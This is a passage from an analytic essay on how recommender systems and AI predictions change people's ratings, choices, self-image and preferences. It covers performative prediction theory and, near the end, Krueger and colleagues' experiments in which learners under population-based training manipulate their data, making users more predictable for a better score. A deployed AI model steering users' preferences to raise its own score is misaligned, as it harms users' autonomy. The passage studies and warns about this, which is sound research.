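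### Liking, or only reporting?

The drift in those ratings could mean that people enjoyed the show more, or only that they gave it a higher number. The best clue comes from the first experiment, in which some participants saw the predicted rating only after the episode had ended, too late to affect how they experienced the jokes. If the prediction worked by putting people in a mood to enjoy the show, it should have had less effect on this group. But its effect was about the same, with average ratings of 3.43 after a high prediction and 2.88 after a low one. The researchers concluded in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* that the anchor probably acts while people are working out their answer.

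Some participants were told that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, the gap between the high and low groups was 0.25 stars instead of 0.70, and it was not statistically significant. The researchers took this to mean that people treat a prediction as information and give it less weight when they trust its source less. That is a reasonable interpretation, but with about thirty people in each group, the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

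In 2019 the team tested whether a different display would remove the effect. The appendix to *Reducing Recommender System Biases* compares seven ways of showing a predicted rating, including plain numbers, stars, bars and a simple yes or no. The researchers raised or lowered the true prediction by one star, and the gap between the resulting ratings ranged from 0.45 stars with the yes-or-no display to 0.80 with a precise number. When people saw no prediction, their average rating matched the recommender's average prediction almost exactly, so the recommender wasn't producing the gaps. In a second study, the effect was stronger when the prediction and the answer used the same format. A real change in enjoyment shouldn't depend on whether the rating form matches the display, so at least part of the effect must come from how people turn a feeling into a score.

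The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which people named their own price for digital songs, from 0 to 99 cents. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a review by the same team, reports that raising a song's predicted rating by one star raised what people were willing to pay by almost 20 per cent, so someone who would have offered 50 cents offered nearly 60. This happened even when participants had to listen to a sample first. They saw stars and answered in cents, so the effect can't be due to the rating and the answer sharing a scale, and they had a reason to answer carefully. Still, a listener who has heard a sample may be unsure how much she will enjoy the song on the tenth hearing, and may treat a high rating as evidence that she will still like it. In that case the recommender has changed her estimate of the song's value, and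 therefore what she wants to buy, but not her taste in music.

The review uses "preference pollution" for the effect of recommendations on the ratings people give afterwards. It also reports that when people saw a list of recommended items without predicted ratings, their own ratings showed no detectable bias. Adding predicted ratings to the list brought the bias back. The jazz listener's home page shows no predicted ratings, so anchoring probably isn't what would change her taste. She might still come to like jazz by hearing it every day for months, but these experiments weren't designed to detect that.

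A better way to test whether seeing a number changes how much people like something, or only the rating they report, would be to ask the same people again a month later without showing them the number. If the inflated ratings had faded, the number had probably changed only their answers. Adomavicius and colleagues note that most studies have looked only at immediate or short-term effects.

### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

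Predictions can also affect what people choose when nobody tells them the prediction. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. A participant may take both boxes or only Box B. Before she chooses, she learns that an AI has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Her choice can't change the contents, so taking both boxes always earns her $1 more than taking Box B alone. But if she thinks the AI can foresee her choice, she may reason that people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it.

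In the first two studies, with 801 participants in total, 41 to 45 per cent took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15 to 26 per cent when a random device decided the contents. Across both studies, the AI framing multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39. No AI had actually predicted anyone's choice.

Trust in the AI's accuracy explains only part of this. Someone who reasons in this way expects 3p dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from both boxes, where p is the chance that the AI predicted her choice correctly. Taking only Box B looks better when p is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at 62 or 63 per cent on average, slightly below that threshold. Those who took only Box B gave much the same estimates as those who took both. Naito and Shirado think the groups differed in whether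 they saw their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain why people took only Box B, since those who knew more about AI were more likely to do so.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For about half of them, it always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest, that they would take both. The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 per cent in the first round to 59.2 per cent in the last because people adapted their choices to match them.

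Naito and Shirado describe the pattern as a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is true in a limited sense. The rise came from the people whom the AI always expected to take both boxes. Box B was empty for them every time, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing that round and had an obvious reason to switch. As with the bank's risky borrower, the prediction came true through its effect on people's money. Among the people whom the AI always expected to take only Box B, the share who did so stayed about the same. The study also had no comparison group in which a random device kept leaving Box B empty, so most of the change may have come from people learning that the box would be empty.

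It also changed participants' choices without changing what they wanted, which was money throughout. When they explained their decisions, they rarely mentioned preferring one option to the other.

In another study, Naito and Shirado asked 303 people about everyday decisions, such as whether to turn down a job interview because another employer had supposedly predicted that loyal candidates would. People gave up the extra option, such as the interview, in 10.6 per cent of cases with no prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had. The human's prediction had more influence here, whereas the product research found that people prefer products that match an algorithm's label to those that match a human's. These results needn't contradict each other, since they concern different decisions, but they make it unsafe to assume that a classification has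 more influence because a machine produced it.

### Pleasing an assessor and resembling a chatbot

People may also change their behaviour before an algorithm has classified them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, studied assessments like those employers and universities use to choose applicants. In twelve studies with 13,342 participants, people who expected an AI assessor emphasised their analytical qualities more, and their intuition and emotions less, than people who expected a human one. They did so because they believed that AI values analytical qualities more. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

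The simplest explanation is that people act strategically, like the music listeners who used the like button more when they thought it counted. An applicant can describe herself as analytical to a program and as warm to an interviewer on the same day without having changed. If the employer trained a hiring model on the answers given to the program, the data would reflect what applicants believed about AI, even if they were wrong about the employer's own system.

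But acting a part can sometimes change how people see themselves. Petro reviews experiments in which people presented themselves to an audience as having a certain trait, for example in a blog post, and afterwards saw themselves as having more of it. The shifts were temporary, and the audience could be imaginary. These experiments suggest how gaming could lead to real change, and partly answer whether people who "play to type" on social media come to believe in the type. The effect reported in the AI assessment studies could still have occurred without any participant changing in this way.

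In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that talking with an AI can change people's self-image without anyone else labelling or assessing them. Ninety-two American adults rated themselves on 20 personality traits, using sliders from 0 to 100, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for an average of about nine minutes, and then rated themselves again. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The others got impersonal topics, such as why cats are popular on the internet. To get a profile of the model's personality, the researchers had it fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers.

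Participants' views of themselves moved toward the chatbot's profile, with an overall effect of 0.51 standard deviations. The shift was statistically significant only in the group that discussed personal topics. The movement on the sliders was small, though the effect size may sound large for nine minutes. The average distance from the chatbot's profile fell from about 21 points per trait to about 19 in the personal group, and by a little under one point in the other group. Longer chats went with larger shifts, but people who were enjoying themselves may have talked for longer.

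Unlike in experiments where people revise their self-ratings after reading an AI's profile of them, the chatbot in this trial hardly ever described anyone's personality. Fewer than 1 per cent of the exchanges mentioned any of the 20 traits. Li and colleagues think that people picked up the chatbot's traits from its way of talking, much as friends come to see themselves as alike. Another possibility is that any pleasant conversation about one's own life may raise people's opinion of themselves. This would also bring them closer to the chatbot's own profile if that profile was mostly flattering, as seems likely for a commercial assistant. A comparison with a gloomy chatbot would help to settle this, but every participant talked to the same model with its default personality.

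The two kinds of influence would also affect a population differently. Labels such as "jazz fan" or "pop fan" differ from person to person, so they can drive people apart, as in the simulation where the recommender split its users into two camps, whereas a chatbot with one personality pulls everyone toward the same point. People in the personal group did become slightly more alike. The average difference between any two of them fell by about 5 per cent, although 33 of the 46 said their self-image had stayed the same.

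### Gaming, reports and wants

The experiments differ in what moved and in whether a working system was involved.

| Experiments | What changed | How long | Was there a real classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and colleagues (restaurant) | Self-image and stated intention to buy | Minutes | No, everyone saw the same advertisement |
| Adomavicius and colleagues (television and jokes) | Star ratings | One session | Yes, except in the first experiment, but researchers altered its output |
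| Naito and Shirado (repeated game) | Choices | Five rounds in one session | No, the predictions were fixed |
| Goergen and colleagues | How people presented themselves | During the assessment | Not needed, since people reacted to the idea of an AI assessor |
| Li and colleagues | Self-image | One chat | No, a real chatbot but no classification |

The evidence is strongest for gaming and for changes in what people report. Studies of the AI assessment effect have included thousands of participants. People's ratings of television, films, songs and jokes have also moved toward the ratings they were told to expect, though mostly in one team's studies.

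The main evidence that people's wants change comes from the advertising studies, the product preferences of people given algorithmic labels, and the prices people offered for songs. In each case, the algorithm's apparent verdict changed what people were inclined to buy, seemingly by changing a belief about themselves or the product. Such a belief can last, but it can also end after one disappointing dinner at the sophisticated restaurant. None of this work establishes that people came to enjoy something they hadn't enjoyed before, which would have to happen for the jazz listener's story to be true.

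Short studies could understate or overstate the long-term effect. Someone who uses a music service every day for a year gets far more exposure than a student who sees one advertisement, and small shifts might add up. Li and colleagues consider this quite likely for self-image, based on earlier research on conversations between people, although they describe the shifts they measured as short-term. But a year also gives people time to get bored, notice that a label is wrong, and hear what their friends are listening to.

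In their experiments with a real recommender, Adomavicius and colleagues also measured only people's responses. They collected ratings that their display had distorted, but they didn't retrain the recommender on those ratings and show people its new predictions.

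## What happens when a model is retrained on people it has changed?

Retraining a recommender on ratings that its own predictions have distorted could make the distortion grow or fade. Economists faced a similar problem with forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on an authoritative forecast and so change the outcome.

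### A forecast that comes true after people have read it

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, describes three scholars' replies to Morgenstern in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a forecast can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. All three wanted to know when a forecast could still come true after people had read it and reacted.

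Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will win 60 per cent of the vote. Some of her supporters decide she doesn't need them and stay at home, so she gets 54. She would have got 56 if the pollster had announced 50, but exactly 55 if he had announced 55.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that such a number always exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning without sudden jumps. If R(p) is the outcome that follows a forecast of p, with both between 0 and 1, then R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. It must therefore equal zero for some p in that range, and a forecast of that p comes true.

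This answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but it doesn't identify which number the pollster should announce. There may also be several numbers that would come true if announced. With a strong bandwagon effect, a forecast of either 30 or 70 per cent might come true, and the pollster would then be choosing the winner.

### From one forecast to a model that learns

A machine-learning model makes separate predictions about many people, and engineers keep updating it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extended the 1954 idea to such models. The paper founded the field and gave the survey its title.

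To illustrate these definitions, suppose a music service has a model with a single parameter, θ, the share of listeners it predicts like jazz. The higher the prediction, the more jazz the service plays, and some listeners come to like it. After deployment, the share who like jazz is 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the service predicted that nobody liked jazz and never promoted it, 30 per cent would still like it.

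The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Here, D(θ) is a population in which a share of 0.3 + 0.5θ like jazz. An engineer normally has data only from the model she deployed, so she knows D(θ) for only one value of θ.

The sensitivity of the map, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. For any two models θ and φ,

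W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε · |θ − φ|.

W is the "earth mover's distance". If the two distributions were heaps of earth, W would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. In the example, raising the prediction by 0.1 changes 5 per cent of listeners from 0 (doesn't like jazz) to 1 (does), so ε is 0.5. If ε were zero, the model would not affect anyone, and retraining it would be ordinary machine learning.

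Engineers compare models by their loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D. A performatively stable model has the lowest risk on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), which means judging every candidate on the data that it would itself produce. In repeated retraining, each new model is the best fit to the data that the last one produced:

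θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ)).

A common loss is the squared error, (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a listener who likes jazz and 0 for one who doesn't. The best fit is then the share of listeners who like jazz. Suppose the service surveys its listeners before promoting anything, finds that share to be 0.3, and deploys a model with θ = 0.3. The model leads the service to play some jazz, and the share rises to 0.45. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.45, which raises the share to 0.525, then 0.5625, and so on toward 0.6. At 0.6 the prediction matches the data, so further retraining changes nothing. Twice as many people now like jazz as would have without the model, but the service can't detect this increase from its current data alone.

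### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here γ describes how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from its best fit. When γ is large, changes in the data move the best fit less. The theorem requires γ to be above zero, a property known as strong convexity. β limits how much a change in a data point can change the slope of the loss with respect to θ, and therefore how far it can move the best fit. So the condition means that people must respond to the model weakly enough for retraining to converge. After k rounds of retraining, the remaining distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance.

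For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1. In the jazz example ε is 0.5, so the distance to 0.6 should at least halve each round. It halves exactly, from 0.3 to 0.15, 0.075 and 0.0375.

The proof compares what happens after deploying one model, θ, with what happens after deploying another, φ. In it, G(θ) is the model that engineers get by retraining on the data they collect after deploying θ.

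1. The data from the two deployments differ by at most ε|θ − φ|, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. Each set of data gives a curve showing the average loss of every possible model. At any given point, the slopes of the two curves differ by at most β times the difference in the data, or βε|θ − φ|.
3. G(φ) is the lowest point of the curve for φ, so the slope of that curve there is zero. The slope of the curve for θ at the same point is therefore at most βε|θ − φ|.
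4. By strong convexity, the slope of the curve for θ is at least γ times the distance from its own lowest point, G(θ). So γ|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ βε|θ − φ|.

Dividing by γ shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks in every round, and every starting point leads to the same model.

Retraining can fail to converge when people respond more strongly. Suppose listeners are contrarians, so that when the model predicts that a share θ like jazz, the actual share is 1 − θ. Then ε is 1, exactly the threshold. A prediction of 0.5 would come true, as the 1954 theorem guarantees, but retraining from 0.3 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one-half and 1 if it is lower. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates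 between 0 and 1. They also show that if the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can jump between extremes however weakly people respond.

Real systems often break these conditions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cut-off. A tiny change in a prediction can then greatly change how the school treats a student, so no fixed ε limits the response. The simulated recommender that promoted an item whenever its estimate of a user's interest passed 0.5 had the same kind of jump. The large neural networks behind many commercial systems also don't have convex losses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes this condition by measuring sensitivity to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The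 theorem therefore suggests what may happen with a commercial recommender but doesn't guarantee it.

The best retraining schedule also depends on how strongly people respond to the model. According to the survey, deploying an updated model after every new piece of data works well when the response is weak. When it is strong, engineers reach a stable model faster if they collect more data between deployments. A company that retrains every few hours could therefore take longer to reach a stable model if its users respond strongly.

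The same arithmetic suggests that retraining would have shrunk the error in the star ratings. Take the viewer whose rating rose from 3.0 to about 3.5 stars because of a faulty prediction of 4.5. If the service retrains on that rating and shows the new prediction to a similar viewer, the next rating is about 3.2, and the one after that about 3.1. The error fades because accurate predictions didn't change viewers' ratings on average. In the jazz example the share doubled because even an accurate prediction that 30 per cent of listeners like jazz leads the service to play more of it. So feedback doesn't always move a system away from what people would have wanted without it.

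### Learning and steering

Retraining led the service to 0.6, but that isn't the prediction with the lowest error. If the model predicts θ, a share of 0.3 + 0.5θ like jazz and each of them adds a loss of (1 − θ)², while everyone else adds θ². The expected loss is therefore

(0.3 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.7 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.30 − 0.10θ.

This falls as θ rises, so the performative optimum is θ = 1. The model then predicts that everyone likes jazz, so the service plays a lot of it, and the true share of listeners who like jazz reaches 0.8. The table compares four models that the service could deploy when 60 per cent of its listeners like jazz.

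| Predicted share, θ | Loss on current data | True share after deployment | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimum) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The optimum is a wrong prediction, since a fifth of listeners still don't like jazz. It still scores best because a population in which 80 per cent agree is easier to predict than one in which 60 per cent do, and this gain outweighs the error from overstating. The optimum also isn't stable. If engineers kept retraining on the resulting data, the prediction would fall to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and eventually return to 0.6.

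Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a simple identity to separate two ways of lowering error. If φ is the model in use now and θ is a possible replacement, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on current data, and reducing it is learning. The part in brackets is the change in error that comes from people responding to the new model, and reducing that is steering. Replacing 0.6 with 1 raises the first term from 0.24 to 0.40, but people's response then lowers the error by 0.20. Ordinary retraining minimizes only the first term, so it would never produce this model.

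Retraining still doubled the share of people who like jazz. It never took the model's influence into account or rewarded the model for having any. So a system can change people a great deal without steering them in this sense, and a change in a population doesn't show that anything in the training favoured that change.

A company could also steer without understanding the distribution map. It could try slightly higher and lower values of θ, wait for listeners to respond, and keep the one that gives the lower error. The survey describes several algorithms that work this way. In the jazz example, every increase in θ lowers the error, so this method would lead to θ = 1. How much a company can gain from it depends partly on its performative power, meaning how far its choices can move people.

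Both retraining and steering can widen the difference between two groups of people. The following example applies a formula from Perdomo and colleagues to invented numbers. Suppose that without any model, 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would like a genre, and that for every five points a prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the true share rises or falls by one point. Retraining settles on predictions of 75 and 25 per cent, which match the true shares. At the performative optimum, the predictions are about 83 and 17 per cent, and the true shares become about 77 and 23 per cent.

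### How bad a stable model can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimum, where L limits how much the loss can change when a data point changes. The two must therefore be close together if people respond weakly. In the jazz example, the formula gives a limit of 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be the worst one available. Suppose the share who like jazz in the earlier example is instead 0.1 + 0.8θ, so that ε is 0.8. This is still below the threshold of 1, so retraining converges to 0.5. The expected loss there is 0.25, which is higher than for any other prediction. Predicting either 0 or 1 would give a loss of only 0.10, because 90% of people would then match the prediction.

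Miller and colleagues trace this to a second threshold, γ/(2β), which is half the first. If ε is at or below this threshold and the distribution map meets a further condition, the graph of loss after deployment against θ has no hills that could send a search for the optimum in the wrong direction. Between the two thresholds, retraining still converges but may end at the top of a hill. The original jazz example has an ε of exactly γ/(2β), which is why its loss after deployment is a straight line.

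In their own construction, the loss after deployment is (γ/2 − εβ)θ² and the stable model is θ = 0. When ε is above γ/(2β), the number in brackets is negative, so the loss falls as θ moves away from zero in either direction. The gap between the stable model and the best one therefore grows without limit as the allowed range of θ widens. In the jazz example, the damage is limited because a predicted share can't go below 0 or above 1.

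All these comparisons measure a model's quality by its prediction error, which matters to whoever deploys the model. In the modified example, the two models with the lowest error would make the population almost uniform, with either 10 or 90 per cent liking jazz. Listeners might well prefer the model with the highest error, under which half of them like jazz.

### Passing every accuracy test

A common test of a model that predicts probabilities is whether it is calibrated. If it gives a thousand people a 70 per cent chance of liking a song, about 700 of them should like it. A stricter version repeats the check within many subgroups, such as young listeners or people who joined last year. When predictions affect outcomes, it isn't obvious that any model could pass, because any prediction may change people in a way that makes it wrong.

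Perdomo proved that engineers can always efficiently find a model that passes to within a small error. The result covers cases where predictions affect people's outcomes but not the features the model uses as inputs. Unlike the retraining theorem, it allows sudden jumps in how people respond. Where necessary, the model chooses at random between slightly different predictions.

Such a model can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, each prediction moves the true probability to within 0.01 of itself. If the model predicts a probability p of one-half or less, the true probability becomes p + 0.01, and if it predicts a higher one, the true probability becomes p − 0.01. A model that switches at random between one-half and a number just above it passes every test of this kind to within a tiny error. But its squared error is about 0.25, no better than predicting one-half for everyone. Predicting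 0 for everyone would give a squared error of 0.01, because 99 per cent of outcomes would then be 0.

The example is extreme, since hardly anyone is that suggestible. But it shows that accurate predictions don't prove that a model describes people without affecting them. Here the model would have caused nearly everything it predicted, yet someone who saw only the matching predictions and outcomes might conclude that it had no effect.

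### The more a model changes people, the less its data reveal

Retraining a model on people it has changed also makes it harder for the model to learn about everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model generalises when the people in its training sample have reacted to earlier versions of it. They derived upper limits on the error that hold with high probability, and found what they call a "change–learn tradeoff".

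Suppose a sample contains n people, and at most m of them change in any round in response to the model's predictions. One part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as n grows. Another part depends on the share who react, m/n, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it unless that share also falls. This second part also grows with each round of retraining, and it grows exponentially if people respond strongly enough. So if a music service wants to know what people who have never used it would like, adding a million more listeners whose tastes it has already influenced may not lower the limit.

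In the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while everyone else does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation app tested in San Francisco, where drivers behave just as it predicts, and then released across the Bay Area, where drivers avoid whatever it recommends. The test would have given the company good reason to trust its model.

German employment records illustrate the limits. Job centres may use a prediction that someone will stay unemployed to decide who gets training, and if the training works, it makes the prediction less likely to come true. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their records within 14 days. With 95 per cent confidence, the retrained model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the training data by no more than 0.3, measured in logarithmic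 loss. For comparison, predicting a 50 per cent chance for everyone gives a loss of about 0.69. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of the 0.3, and the people whose records had changed accounted for the rest, although they made up 3 per cent of the sample.

The 0.3 is an upper limit on the error, and the real error could be far smaller. The calculation also treats every change in the records as a reaction to predictions. Historical records of predictions are rarely available, and Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration.

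They advise keeping the first model, fitted before anyone had reacted, and using the later data to estimate how people respond. This combination gives the tightest guarantees. The music service would keep its model from before the jazz promotion and treat each later dataset as evidence about its own influence.

### How far this matches Hacking's loop

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that Hacking's looping effect arises in machine learning too but "is not adequately captured in our formalism". They don't explain why performative prediction, which looks like a mathematical version of the effect, falls short. Comparing the two accounts suggests some reasons.

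| Hacking's loop | Performative prediction | What the mathematics leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A classification | A prediction, which depends on θ | The stereotype or theory attached to a label |
| People change in response | The distribution map, D(θ) | How people see themselves, and why they change |
| Experts revise the category | Retraining changes θ | New categories, and new rules about who belongs |
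| Institutions and public knowledge | Part of whatever makes D(θ) what it is | Changes in the institutions themselves |
| Each round builds on the last | D(θ) depends only on the current model | The effects of earlier models |

The third row shows the most important difference. Retraining can give a feature more or less weight, much as psychiatrists came to treat hearing voices as a stronger sign of schizophrenia. But the outcome that the model predicts has to mean the same thing in every round, or the errors from different rounds couldn't be compared. In psychiatry, changing the criteria also changed who counted as having the condition. When a large number of alters became a standard symptom of multiple personality, experts changed the definition itself, which changing θ can't do. Retraining also can't create a kind of person that wasn't among the possible outcomes at the start.

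*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the basic distribution map responds to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. This missing memory matters more for preferences. Suppose the music service reaches 0.6 and then stops promoting jazz altogether. The map puts the share who like jazz back at 0.3. That would be a reasonable description of people who click on whatever is at the top of the page, but a poor one of people whose taste has changed. The map describes only the data, so it can't distinguish a change in what people report from a change in what they want.

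Models with state, meaning models that keep track of the population's current condition, close part of this gap. In the version that Rodemann and colleagues use, each new distribution depends on both the previous one and the model now in use:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁, θₜ),

where d is the distribution of the data and Tr is the rule that takes it from one round to the next. Suppose that in each round the share of jazz lovers moves a fifth of the way toward 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the service stops promoting jazz after reaching 0.6, the share falls to 0.54, then to about 0.49, and approaches 0.3 only slowly. Gavin Brown and colleagues, whose 2022 work introduced this extension, proved that retraining can still converge to a stable model. They judge each model by the distribution that the population would settle into if the model stayed in place. This suits tastes that fade once the promotion stops. If a teenager's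 year of jazz changes her for life, the population may settle somewhere different depending on its history, and a single resting point for each model wouldn't describe it.

Other extensions add features of Hacking's cases to the basic theory. The survey lists versions in which several organisations make competing predictions, people influence their neighbours, or people lose trust in a model after inaccurate predictions. These add something like the rival doctors and the social life of people diagnosed with multiple personality. But they keep the categories and the meaning of the outcome fixed.

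This gap may matter less for automatic retraining than for psychiatry, because a recommender that predicts clicks keeps the same definition of a click from one version to the next. The theory also fits some classifications better than others. A stable model is more like the labels that worried Laimann, which people change to fit, than those Hacking saw people outgrow.

### Should anyone be looking for an equilibrium?

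In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that researchers on performative prediction are wrong to treat a model's influence on what it predicts as a technical problem to solve. They see this influence as a permanent condition of using predictions to make decisions. They draw on fifteen years of applied machine learning in government, including work on a system that helps prosecutors decide which cases to handle first. Such a system affects which witnesses get interviewed and what evidence gets analysed, so it changes the cases it is supposed to assess. They think the right response is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking".

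They have two main reasons. First, the best model changes as the institution and the people it serves change, so instead of searching for it, they would ask whether a model does better than current practice. Second, choosing what a model should aim for is a political decision. It belongs to the people responsible for the institution, who should revisit it as the model's effects appear. The mathematics can't replace that decision, since nothing in the jazz example determines whether 30, 60 or 80 per cent of people ought to like jazz.

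The objection is less convincing as a case against studying equilibria. De Unánue and Sobrino themselves rely on performative stability when they discuss how to evaluate a system whose deployment changes the conditions of the evaluation. They combine searching for stable points with continuous monitoring and the power to revise objectives. Some of the clearest warnings against settling for a stable model also come from research on performative prediction, including the proof that a stable model can be the worst one available.

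An organisation can also reach an equilibrium without looking for one. If the music service retrains every week and nobody reviews the results, it will approach the performatively stable value of 0.6 even if its managers never chose it. Managers who wanted to stay near 0.3 would have to promote less jazz or stop letting the prediction decide how much to play. To know whether either change was necessary, they would need to estimate how strongly their listeners respond, which the theory calls ε.

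## When does a system gain by changing what people want?

Even if the managers knew how strongly their listeners respond, they wouldn't know whether the service's training rewards that response. In the jazz example, ordinary retraining increased the number of jazz lovers without rewarding the increase. Steering would have increased the number because doing so lowered the error.

As engineers build better recommenders, preference drift that raises the score will tend to grow, because better software is better at finding whatever raises the score. If no objective rewards the drift, it may grow or shrink.

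### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) developed the idea that a learning system might gain from this second kind of drift. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. When winter snow changes the data for a crash predictor trained in summer, the predictor hasn't caused the shift. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake does cause a shift, and a welcome one. The shift is a problem when it raises the algorithm's score in a way the designers didn't intend, as when a recommender improves its accuracy by making users more predictable.

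Some of these shifts change who uses a service, and others change what each user likes. A news site full of inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, and its predictions may then improve even though none of the remaining readers has changed. Only a change in what someone likes can be a preference shift, but an overall accuracy figure wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of change.

In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is hidden if the training method wouldn't teach the system that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited data and computing power. Suppose engineers train a recommender only to predict the next click. Making a listener more predictable today would improve its score next month, but the training doesn't connect that score to today's recommendation. The incentive is present but hidden, and it stays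 hidden only while the training method stays the same.

Even when a recommender's incentive to change people is hidden, it can still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive over rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences as they are, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### Two small tests and a change of training method

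If a real recommender doesn't manipulate its users, its training may have hidden the incentive to do so, or manipulation may have been too hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive its training revealed.

In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is fixed at zero from the next round onwards. Suppose both numbers start with a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number raises its average error from 1 to about 1.25, but removes the error on the other after the first round. Over two rounds, the average total error is 4 if the learner predicts zero for both numbers, and about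 3.5 if it predicts just over 0.5 for one of them each time.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. But training counts only the current round, so the learner should always defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test, because it accepts a lower score now for better circumstances later. A recommender does something similar if it accepts a worse prediction today in return for a more predictable user tomorrow.

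Learners with ordinary training almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as how fast a model learns. It trains many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of performance didn't change, but learners in large populations with frequent selection often failed both tests. One reason is that selection can reward performance over a longer period than each copy's own training does. A copy that happens to cooperate does better in later rounds, so it scores well when the learners are compared and gets copied.

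This can't be the whole explanation, because some learners failed even when selection happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues illustrate another mechanism with an example in which five copies all cooperate and earn 0.

1. One copy switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it.
2. In the next round the new defector also earns 0.5, but the original one now suffers from its own earlier defection and earns −0.5.
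3. Selection replaces the original defector with a copy of the new one, and the cycle starts again.

Defection never spreads beyond two of the five copies, although it always gives a higher reward in the current round. Selection favours cooperation here, even without taking future rewards into account, because copies that cooperate now probably also cooperated in the last round and are now benefiting from it. A simpler learning method without selection failed in 10 of 30 runs for a similar reason, but only from a starting point that the researchers chose to make this possible.

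They also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. By design, readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and types of reader who liked the top article came back more often. Even the ordinary recommenders changed their readers, but those with population-based training became accurate sooner and changed both the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left.

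The comparison between the two sets of recommenders is better evidence of an incentive than the drift itself. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training changed readers more when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. This fits the idea that only fairly capable systems gain from changing people, although the pattern also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests. The researchers chose how the simulated readers would respond, so the simulation can't show that real news services work this way, but it does show that engineers can change how much a system alters its users without changing its objective.

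### Moving learners between environments

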